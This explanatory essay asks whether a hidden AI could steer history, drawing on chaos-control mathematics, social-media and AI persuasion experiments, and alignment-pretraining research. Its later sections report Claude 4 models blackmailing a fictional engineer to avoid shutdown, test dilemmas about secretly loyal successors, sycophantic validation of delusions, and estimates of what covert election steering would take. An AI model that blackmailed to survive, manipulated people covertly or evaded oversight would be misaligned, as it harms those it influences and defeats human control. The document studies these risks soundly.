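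The British survey is the better guide to public opinion, even though a random sample of the institute's size would be more precise. If 10 per cent of such a sample chose one future, the true figure for the population would almost certainly lie within about half a percentage point of that, whereas the British figures could be off by about three points through chance alone. But the British panel was selected and weighted to resemble the population, while the institute's respondents selected themselves. They had probably come across the institute's website or Tegmark's book, and they cared enough about superintelligence to fill in a questionnaire.

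Collecting more answers does not correct this kind of error. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its presidential election poll and predicted that Alf Landon would win, but Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states.

A self-selected poll can show that some people find an idea attractive and suggest what to study next. Researchers would need a representative sample and a question about religious belief to test Tegmark's guess that the protector god would appeal to people for religious reasons.

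Even with a representative sample, the twelve options would make the results hard to interpret. People who want a kind machine in charge might split their votes between the protector god and the benevolent dictator, so a small share for the protector god would not prove that they object to secrecy. Researchers could test this more clearly by describing the same helpful machine to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that everybody knows about it and the other that almost nobody does, and asking both whether they would want to live under it.

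## What mathematics says about steering with small changes

In some of these stories, small changes grow, as when Andrew Harlan prevents a war in the next century by jamming a clutch in *The End of Eternity*. In others, small changes average out, as in Asimov's psychohistory, or die out, as in Fritz Leiber's story.

A machine that steers history needs its own small interventions to grow, or they would achieve nothing, and everyone else's to fade, or it could not predict where its own would lead. It is unlikely to get both, because a system that magnifies one small change will generally magnify others of the same size, including those that nobody noticed.

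### Lorenz and the butterfly

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz re-ran a computer model of the weather and entered one of its dozen or so variables as .506 instead of .506127, a difference of about one part in 4,000. The model produced a dramatically different forecast, as Campbell (2025) recounts in *National Geographic*.

In *Deterministic nonperiodic flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied systems that follow fixed equations, with no randomness, yet never settle into a repeating pattern. He found that they are ordinarily unstable, so two slightly different states can evolve into considerably different ones. Mathematicians call this *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*, a defining feature of *chaos*. Since nobody can observe the whole atmosphere without error, Lorenz concluded that precise weather forecasts for the distant future were probably impossible.

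The butterfly image came later, when Lorenz (1972) asked in the title of his talk, *Predictability*, whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He left the question open but pointed out that if a flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He added that if one flap matters, so do all the butterfly's other flaps, those of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of more powerful creatures such as humans. He proposed that over the years such tiny disturbances change the order in which tornadoes and other weather events occur, but not how often they occur.

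He also pointed out that anyone who disturbs the atmosphere will never know what it would have done otherwise. The AI in "Cat Pictures Please" has the same problem when it tries to judge whether it helped Stacy.

### A push and an error grow together

Sensitive dependence gives a small push a large effect, but it also ruins the forecast needed to aim it. The *doubling map*, a very simple chaotic system, shows how closely the two effects match. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops any whole-number part, so x becomes 2x modulo 1. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, then 0.2 (because 1.2 loses its 1), then 0.4, then 0.8.

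Suppose a number represents the state of a society, with war below 0.5 and peace above it, and a small gap between two states doubles at every step. After 20 steps, the gap is about a million times larger. A shift of 0.5 is enough to turn any war into peace, and a steerer can produce it 20 steps later by pushing the state now by only about 0.0000005.

The same push also turns any peace into war, so the steerer has to know which is coming. But errors in the forecast double with each step too. A steerer who knows the present state to within 0.0001 may be wrong by 0.0002 after one step and by about 0.4 after 12, when the forecast is hardly better than a guess. A push made 20 steps ahead still changes the outcome, but it is as likely to start a war as to prevent one.

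The steerer could instead aim only 12 steps ahead, at the limit of what they can foresee. That takes a push of 0.5 divided by 4,096, or about 0.00012, which is almost the same as their error. The two are close because the push and the error grow at the same rate, so a push that will matter before the error makes the forecast useless has to start out at least about as large as the error. For anyone who acts once and cannot look again, the minimum necessary change therefore depends on the size of their error.

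A steerer who measured 10,000 times more accurately could use a push 10,000 times smaller, but would see only about 13 steps further ahead. Better measurement may help even less with the weather. According to Lorenz, errors in the weather's large features double in about three days, so halving them would extend the forecast by about three days. Errors in fine details, such as the positions of single clouds, double within hours and then seem to spread to the large features, so halving those errors would extend the forecast by only hours.

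### Looking again

Steering works much better if the steerer can measure the state and push it at every step. Suppose they want the state to alternate between 1/3 and 2/3. Under the doubling map, a state that starts at exactly 1/3 does this forever, but the slightest error drives it away from these values. The steerer measures how far the state has strayed and pushes it back by that amount.

Their measurement may be off by as much as 0.0001, so a push may leave an error of that size, which doubles to 0.0002 by the next step. Another measurement error of 0.0001 could then lead them to push by 0.0003, which again leaves an error of at most 0.0001. The error never builds up, so they can hold the state in place with pushes of no more than 0.0003 for as long as they keep measuring.

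Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, turned this idea into a general method. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths within its motion, all unstable, so it passes close to each but never stays. The controller picks the path with the best results, waits until the system comes near it, and then once each cycle slightly adjusts something it can control, such as a valve on a chemical reactor.

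*The Control of Hamiltonian Chaos* compares the task to bringing a ball bearing to rest on a saddle. The ball rolls towards the middle from the front and back but falls off at the sides, so the controller has to cancel only its sideways motion.

The controller doesn't need the system's equations, because a long enough record of the system's behaviour reveals the repeating paths and how the system leaves them. But the controller may have to wait a long time for the system to come close enough to one of these paths to be caught. Ott and colleagues calculated that halving the largest permitted push more than doubles the average wait. If random noise then disturbs the system too much for the permitted pushes to correct, it leaves the path and wanders until it happens to return.

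Later work shortened the wait by using the system's sensitivity to send it towards a target. In the doubling map, a steerer limited to pushes of 0.0003 would wait about 1,700 steps on average for the state to come within reach of 1/3 or 2/3. But a push of at most about 0.00012 from the state's estimated position can aim it at either point 12 steps later, with corrections on the way. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) describes a case in which targeting took about 10 units of time to reach a state that would normally take 10 billion. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) were the first to steer a real chaotic system to a target this way, in a laboratory experiment. Ott's survey *Controlling Chaos* (2006) lists experiments in which researchers controlled lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions.

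These methods can only steer a system toward behavior that was possible without intervention. If the system is not chaotic, small pushes will barely change it.

Lorenz proposed that small disturbances leave the frequency of tornadoes unchanged, but he was writing about disturbances that nobody directs. A controller who holds a system on one path keeps it from reaching any state off that path, so someone who could do this to a society might abolish war rather than just postpone it. The system would start to wander again soon after the pushes stopped, though.

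The doubling map allows a direct comparison between one perfect nudge and continual correction, over 20 steps:

| | One push at the start | A push at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each push | 0.0000005 | Up to 0.0003 |
| Error the steerer can afford | Less than about 0.0000005 | 0.0001 |
| Total pushing | 0.0000005 | Up to 0.006 |
| After a surprise | The plan fails | The next push allows for it |

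The single push is much easier to hide, but it requires measurements about 200 times more accurate. Continual correction may take 12,000 times as much pushing, though the steerer can do it with poor eyesight. (Some methods don't observe the system at all. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) mentions regular or even random disturbances that can settle a chaotic system into a repeating pattern, but they are of little use to someone who wants a particular result at a particular time.)

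### How ISEE-3 reached a comet

NASA had used both kinds of control on a spacecraft years before Ott and colleagues published their method. It launched ISEE-3 in 1978 to observe the solar wind from an orbit around L1, a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth in the direction of the Sun. Orbits there are unstable, like the ball on the saddle. Controllers kept the spacecraft in place for about four years with 15 short burns. According to eoPortal's *ISEE-3 / ICE (International Cometary Explorer) mission*, the burns came 82 days apart on average, and each changed the spacecraft's speed by about two metres per second, a slow jogging pace.

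By 1982 NASA wanted to send a spacecraft to the comet Giacobini-Zinner. A new launch would have been expensive, but ISEE-3 was already in space with plenty of fuel left. The flight director, Robert Farquhar, worked out how to use small burns to set up five passes by the Moon, whose gravity would supply most of the change in course. On the last pass, in December 1983, the spacecraft flew about 120 kilometres above the lunar surface and left the Earth-Moon system. In September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to fly past a comet, 7,862 kilometres from the nucleus, according to NASA's *ISEE-3/ICE*. Ott says the plan depended on the chaotic motion of a spacecraft under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon.

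The mission shows that small changes can have a large effect, but it took more than one. The spacecraft needed 15 burns to get from its orbit around L1 to its escape. According to eoPortal, only four were planned, so the others were presumably corrections. Brandt explains in *The International Cometary Explorer (ICE) Mission to Comets Giacobini-Zinner and Halley* that astronomers photographed the returning target in April 1984, early enough to change the spacecraft's course if necessary, and found the comet where they expected.

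*Alternative gravity-assist sequences for the ISEE-3 escape trajectory* (Muhonen, Davis and Dunham, 1984) describes several very different series of lunar passes that could also have got the spacecraft there, though less efficiently.

Farquhar had some advantages over anyone trying to steer a society. He knew the equations of gravity and where the Moon would be, and his plans would not change the Moon's orbit.

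### Unknown equations

Nobody has equations for a society that are nearly as good as those for gravity. The method of Ott and colleagues can work without equations, but it needs a system that keeps returning to nearly the same state, so that the controller can learn what happens next. A chemical reactor may do this many times a day, but a society may never come close enough to an earlier state for the controller to learn from it.

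Nonlinear systems can be chaotic, but they can also settle down, as when an animal population levels off at the number its food supply can support. Peter Turchin, who founded cliodynamics (the mathematical study of history), therefore goes too far when he argues that complexity and nonlinear interactions make it virtually certain that societies are chaotic. If some parts of a society do settle down, they will be easier to predict but harder to move with a small push.

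In *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics*, a blog essay, Turchin concludes that Hari Seldon's precise forecasts are impossible. In Asimov's story, it takes a mutant, the Mule, to upset Seldon's plan, but Turchin writes that "we are all 'Mules'", since everybody's choices keep pushing history off course, usually by very little. He still expects large patterns to survive. If a peak of unrest is coming, individuals can hurry it, delay it or change its height, but not prevent it.

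He made such a forecast himself, predicting that political violence would peak around 2020, give or take a few years. The unrest in the United States that year and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 fit the forecast well, but one success with a window of several years is limited evidence for a theory of history.

Individual lives are hard to forecast even with a lot of data. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used records of American children from birth to age nine to predict 484 facts about them and their families at age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, the median score was 0.03. The paper's elaborate models barely beat a simple one that used a single earlier fact. Measures that combined several answers were easier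 to predict than single answers, as the averages picture suggests, but their median score was only 0.06.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which adults would have a child within three years. Some used official records covering the whole population, while others used a survey with fewer than 1,000 known outcomes to learn from.

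The best model based on official records correctly predicted 64 per cent of the people who had a child, but only 55 per cent of those it picked had one. The best survey model found 66 per cent, and 91 per cent of its picks were right. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have children. On this evidence, Kritzer's search engine might predict people's lives better than a government with complete files on them, because people tell it their plans.

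Seldon was right that crowds can be easier to forecast than individual people. About 15 per cent of the nearly six million people in the official records, or some 880,000, had a child in that period. If each case were an independent matter of chance, the total would typically vary by only about 900. Real totals vary much more because a recession or a new law affects many people at once.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns against concluding from poor predictions that lives are inherently unpredictable, because richer data might help. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much it could improve predictions of births by simulating the chance events involved in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Their best survey model scored 0.76 out of 1. On the same measure, they estimated that a forecaster who knew everything except how those chance events would turn out would score only about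 0.86 to 0.94.

Poor forecasts don't prove that a small push would have large effects, either. A lottery is unpredictable, but buying someone a coffee won't change the winning numbers in any way the buyer could use. Steering requires a system that responds to pushes, and these studies did not test for that. Their forecasts also covered several years without being updated with new information, which is much harder than correcting a plan every week.

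### People who react and rivals who push back

Asimov assumed that a forecast would fail if people heard it. Turchin doubts this, partly because most people ignore what professors predict. Even when people do react, a forecaster can sometimes allow for it. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers would take the coast road if there were no forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast deters 2 per cent of all drivers. A forecast of 60 per cent would be wrong, because only 48 per cent would then go, but a forecast of 50 per cent would be right. Seldon would need to know how people react, which is hard, but he would not always need to keep the forecast secret.

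Rivals cause more trouble. In the doubling map, suppose someone else pushes the state by 0.001 at every step. The disturbance doubles before the steerer sees it, so the steerer needs pushes of up to 0.0023 to stay on course, instead of 0.0003. If the rival is also trying to hold a course, each must be able to push more than twice as hard as the other, which is impossible. Both have a reason to keep pushing harder until at least one of them is no longer making small changes. The model is far too simple to explain a war, but the conflict in *Person of Interest* escalates in much the same way once Samaritan and the Machine start working against each other.

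### Which fictional devices survive

Harlan's jammed clutch works because the Eternals can visit the later century and see what happened, but it would be hopeless for someone who had to act once and wait. The Director in *Travelers* goes further and sends agents back until one of them succeeds. Anyone who can try both war and peace and keep the better result needs little foresight, so time travel provides the feedback that measurement provides in a real control system. Without time travel, a machine could prevent a distant war with one tiny act only by luck.

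A single act can still have a reliable effect if the process connecting the two is stable. Once Giskard lets the device on Earth run, the radioactivity will rise for 150 years despite any small disturbances. He has much less reason to expect that people will respond by settling the galaxy.

Seldon's thousand-year timetable would fail, but the hidden psychologists who keep repairing it use a method that could work in principle. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" do something similar when they treat each act of disobedience as data for the next problem. This might keep an economy steady without a long forecast, but it does not support Susan Calvin's belief that the Machines also know which distant future would be best for humanity. Sterling's network, which recalibrates when the wrong person turns up, is perhaps the most believable, because it plans only a few errands ahead and quickly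 finds out whether they worked.

Turchin thinks prediction is overrated and that social science should aim at bringing about good outcomes. The mathematics partly supports him, since a controller can keep a system on course even when nobody could forecast it for long. But continual correction is harder to keep secret than a single nudge, because there are more acts to explain away and the result may look suspicious. An uncontrolled doubling map has only about one chance in a million of switching between the lower and upper halves at every one of 20 steps, so anyone who saw it do this for long would suspect interference. To avoid suspicion, a steering machine would have to let its society go wrong now and then, much as Tegmark's protector god has to let some accidents happen.

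## What experiments show about small influences on people

A steering machine works only if people respond to its small interventions. Experiments can test whether people do, which the mathematics of chaos cannot settle. Researchers choose at random who sees a change and compare that group's average behaviour with everyone else's. Because the result is an average, it can show that some people responded without showing which ones.

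### A reminder to vote

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, nearly every adult American who opened Facebook saw a reminder to vote. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) used the reminder as an experiment, reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. About 60 million users saw a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it, and photographs of up to six friends who had. About 611,000 saw the message without the photographs, and about 613,000 saw no message.

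The researchers matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the faces than among those who saw no message, or about four extra voters per thousand. The message without faces made no measurable difference, though the estimate was uncertain by about half a point either way.

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains how an effect of four in a thousand can add up to many votes. The 6.3 million matched users came from states with about 40 per cent of registered voters. Multiplying their number by 0.0039 gives about 25,000 extra votes, and dividing by 0.4 to allow for the other states gives about 60,000. People were also more likely to vote if a close friend had seen the faces, which added an estimated 280,000 votes. The total of 340,000 was 0.14 per cent of the voting-age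 population.

These totals are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points, so the estimate of 60,000 votes could be as low as 9,000 or as high as 110,000. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and found a turnout of 74.08 per cent among people assigned to the messages and 73.91 per cent among those assigned to none, a gap that chance could explain. After they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the effect was 0.24 points and statistically significant. They estimated that the messages produced 270,000 extra votes, two-thirds of them cast by close friends of people assigned to the messages.

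An extra 340,000 voters could decide a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Florida has about 6 per cent of American adults, so its share of the extra voters would be about 20,000. Al Gore would have won if those voters had favoured him by 51.4 to 48.6 per cent. If Facebook had existed then, someone who showed the reminder only to Gore's supporters would have needed to reach about 138,000 of them to change the result, counting only its direct effect. Those who saw the reminder would have found nothing odd in it, and the others would not have known they had missed it.

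Reminders may matter more in elections that few people follow. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, people used a simulated Facebook with or without reminders about a special election. Among the 267 who saw reminders, the number who had heard of the election rose from 55 to 131. In a group of the same size that saw none, it rose from 44 to 50. Greater awareness of an election may not lead to a similar increase in voting.

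### The news feed experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook secretly changed what some of its users saw. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report the results for 689,003 people in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. In one group, each post containing a positive word had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed each time the user viewed it. Another group lost negative posts in the same way, and comparison groups lost posts at random.

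People who saw fewer positive posts wrote one fewer positive word per thousand words. The average participant wrote fewer than 200 words that week, so this amounts to one missing positive word for every five or six people. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, about equally small. The largest effects were about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another.

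Pew Research Center pointed out that in a sample this large, even tiny differences are statistically significant. The experiment also measured people's words rather than their feelings, and someone whose friends seem gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact.

Kramer and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that the effects were small. They argued that small effects still matter at Facebook's scale, where even their smallest one would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That calculation is fair, but it does not make the study comparable to the one on voting. A few hundred votes can matter a great deal because an election's result depends on whether the total passes a threshold, while a country's cheerful words are not added up to decide a result.

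The experiment is better known for how Facebook treated its users. Critics objected that participants had consented only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside review, according to *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent or people's right to opt out.

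The Facebook experiment that left posts out of people's feeds is closer to the stories than the other one. The feed already left out most of what people's friends posted, so nobody could have noticed a few more omissions. The public found out more than two years later, because the researchers published a paper.

### Suggestions that finish a sentence

A writing assistant can influence people while they are working out what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both their writing and their answers to a later survey towards that side.

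Some of the same researchers later tested whether people notice. Sterling Williams-Ceci led their two experiments, which had 2,582 participants (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. As some of them typed, an AI model suggested phrases in favour of the tests, and they could accept a phrase by pressing the tab key. Others wrote without help, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

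On a five-point scale, people who got the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions. These people were probably more likely than others to disagree with the suggestions, so their shift is hard to explain as prior agreement with the AI.

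About three-quarters of the participants who had the AI's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, on topics such as the death penalty, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others just afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift towards the AI's position, whereas in *Westworld* people revolt when they learn what the machine has done to them.

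This is the best evidence so far for the stories' premise that an influence can change people's minds without their noticing it. But the researchers measured opinions only in the short term, and the shift may have faded within days.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an AI assistant can influence people's writing. The writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from the ideas the assistant showed them. A machine could therefore steer a writer by selecting which of their beliefs to bring to mind, without getting them to say anything they didn't believe.

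An AI writing assistant can also change how readers see a writer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI, and 11,091 others judge the writers without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. With AI, writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. In a further test, readers found AI writing more persuasive when it distorted more. The writers objected to many of the distortions in how they came across, but preferred the AI's text even when they knew about them. In *Avogadro Corp*, by contrast, the email program ELOPe has to hide its changes from the staff.

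### Arguments with chatbots

Chatbots that argue openly can also change minds. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political position, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. In the average condition, a model instructed to persuade them moved their opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

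The models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information, though some of it was false. In the most persuasive conditions they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of these were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Yet when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and persuaded no better. The errors may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims. They are a risk for a machine that must stay hidden, because a listener can look up a false claim.

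Tailoring a message to its recipient helped much less in experiments than it does in the stories. Kritzer's AI chooses an advertisement for a particular pastor, and ELOPe rewrites a message for a particular manager. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. But the models in Hackenburg's study had at most people's opinions, their reasons and a few facts such as their age and party. A search engine with years of someone's questions might do better.

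An election is a harder test because people often already have a candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved support by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Although the AI had instructions to stick to facts, it made more inaccurate claims when it supported right-leaning candidates.

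The same team found larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. David Rand, one of the researchers, said about one in ten people there changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. In the Star's *Studies* (2025), he also noted that intentions "aren't the same as actual votes".

Later work has addressed two doubts about these results. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI had sizeable effects on what people did, including signing real petitions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions.

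These results do not show that chatbots are good at hidden steering. Participants in the American election experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. People can also close a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would sit through a long political argument outside a paid survey. A reminder or a writing suggestion takes much less attention.

### Conversations people chose to have

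*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI affects people in ordinary use, rather than in experiments. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, mostly by having AI models classify them so that nobody had to read people's private messages. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgments or take actions at odds with their own values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. In the most common severe form, the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. This happened in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of this kind.

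In some conversations, Claude told people that they really were the targets of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote messages for them to send to a partner or relative. Some people sent the messages and regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. Many more such cases may have left no trace, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice has little reason to come back and say so.

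The count of severe cases is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a check more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard for counting rare events. If the model wrongly graded one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up most of the severe cases counted.

Transcripts cannot show whether Claude intended any of this. Users often asked for the validation or the script, and they gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. A model that has learned to please people would behave this way even if it had no plan to influence them.

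Errors in a common direction, such as consistently favouring one party or one company, would be better evidence that Claude had a plan. The delusions it confirmed seem to have followed what each user was already inclined to believe, which counts against a plan. But Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation separately, so they could have missed a slight bias across thousands of conversations, which is what a competent attempt at steering would produce.

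### From an average to a result

Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing-suggestion experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". In 2016, about 22,000 Trump voters changing sides would have flipped the state, but Trump would still have become president without Pennsylvania. Someone who didn't know in advance which state would be close and decisive would have to influence many more people.

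Suppose a steering machine is trying to win a state with six million voters. It forecasts a tie, but its forecasts of the winning margin are typically off by three percentage points, or 180,000 votes. The table shows how much a secret push would improve its chances if forecast errors follow a bell curve.

| Votes added to one side's margin | Voters who must change sides | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
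| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 537 | 269 | 50.1% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 71% |
| 300,000 | 150,000 | 95% |

The ability to shift 537 votes, the margin that decided Florida, would have been almost useless to anyone planning ahead. Showing the Facebook reminder to everyone in this imaginary state might bring out about 20,000 extra voters. Showing it only to one side's supporters would bring out about half as many, raising that side's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. A machine that could do this in hundreds of elections would win a few more of them, but could not identify which ones.

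The machine would have to change 150,000 votes to be 95 per cent sure of deciding one election. If one conversation in 25 changed a vote, as in the American experiment, that would take 3.75 million conversations. If only a third of the changes lasted until election day, it would take more than 11 million conversations, in a state with six million voters. Better polling would reduce the number, but the operation would still be far too large to look like an accident.

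Elections are also an unusually easy target, because they happen on a set date and a vote count decides the winner. A machine trying to prevent a war would have no such threshold to aim for, and no experiment has tested whether small influences on many people add up to that kind of result. Even an election victory settles only who takes office. In *Person of Interest*, Samaritan alters the vote count in a New York election to secure the result it wants, then has the winner killed so that her deputy will take office.

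## Whether stories about AI change how AI models behave

A language model is trained to predict text that includes novels, plot summaries and arguments about AI, so it is trained on stories about HAL and Skynet before any developer tells it that it is an AI. When a developer does, the model has to predict how an AI would behave, and it bases that prediction partly on fiction. If the AIs in its training text mostly deceive people, the model may do the same. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where *misaligned* means acting against the developers' intentions.

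Companies train their models further before releasing them, and this later training might erase any effect the stories had. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's behaviour both before and after the later training.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models on text that differed mainly in its coverage of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading companies' models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the documents in all. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, which showed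 AI misbehaving in one case and behaving well in the other.

Language models wrote the nearly 15 million extra documents, which took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. Each describes an AI facing a serious choice, what the AI does and why it rejects the alternative.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values while it appears obedient to evaluators. For 2,671 of the questions, the extra documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether a model had learned more than the answers.

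| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, other questions | Matched questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

(For the last column, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

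The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the questions without matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time, so the model that picked it 51 per cent of the time showed no clear preference for misbehaving, and on the other questions the bad examples made no difference. But when the researchers used the bad examples only in the last stages of this first training, the rate on the matched questions rose to 67 or 74 per cent, depending on the timing.

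The later training taught the models to converse and follow instructions, and included some safety examples. The benefit of the good examples lasted through it. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples throughout its earlier training ended up better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The models given the bad examples late in their earlier training remained worse than the one trained only on ordinary text, at 42 and 43 per cent.

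All these figures come from single questions with two options, and choosing the better option is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task. An AI that secretly steers history might do well on such a test, because each of its acts looks harmless on its own. The researchers also trained each version only once because of the cost, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Their later training left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies use, in which a model is rewarded for good results.

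### Five thousand novels about good machines

If good examples help this much, someone could write more of them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, once suggested this as a joke. His grants programme later gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to have AI generate about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well. When Alexander announced the grant, he was still working out how to get the novels into the text that companies use to train AI models.

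Tice and colleagues thank Silverbook's team for stories used in some experiments. In a side test, the researchers trained models on two collections of fiction. One contained 5,219 book-length works, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being identified only by an invented marker. Neither collection worked nearly as well as the documents in the main experiment, but the shorter stories helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was the being in them.

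Most of a novel is scenery, plot and other characters, which may be one reason for the poor result. Another is that the documents in the main experiment closely resembled the test questions, whereas Huck's companion never faces a test dilemma such as designing its successor. Tice and colleagues think this resemblance may be the main reason for the difference. If so, the fall from 45 to 9 per cent is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in unfamiliar situations. Even the questions without matching documents came from a textbook on AI safety, so they covered much the same dilemmas.

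The result is discouraging for Silverbook's project, though a larger model might learn more from a subtle story.

### Stories that follow a constitution

Researchers at Anthropic got better results from fiction. In tests in 2025, the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so they treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs usually do in such stories. As evidence, the researchers report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

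The evidence that science fiction is to blame is weaker than headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) suggest. Kutasov and colleagues did not remove science fiction from a model's training data to see whether the blackmail stopped, and stories about well-behaved AI could reduce blackmail even if stories about malicious AI had not caused it. Tice and colleagues' filter comes closer to testing whether fiction is the cause, but it also removed news and research about AI.

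To change the model's expectations, Kutasov and colleagues generated stories about AI that behaves as Anthropic wants Claude to. They gave a model Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act, followed by a note saying that Claude had written the story below, and the model then wrote the story. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on 14 million tokens of them noticeably reduced misbehaviour in the tests.

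A later set of about 12,000 stories focused on the AI's state of mind. In these stories, the AI sets boundaries, copes with criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator describes its thoughts. Training models on the stories as well as on documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the documents alone. The best combination of documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

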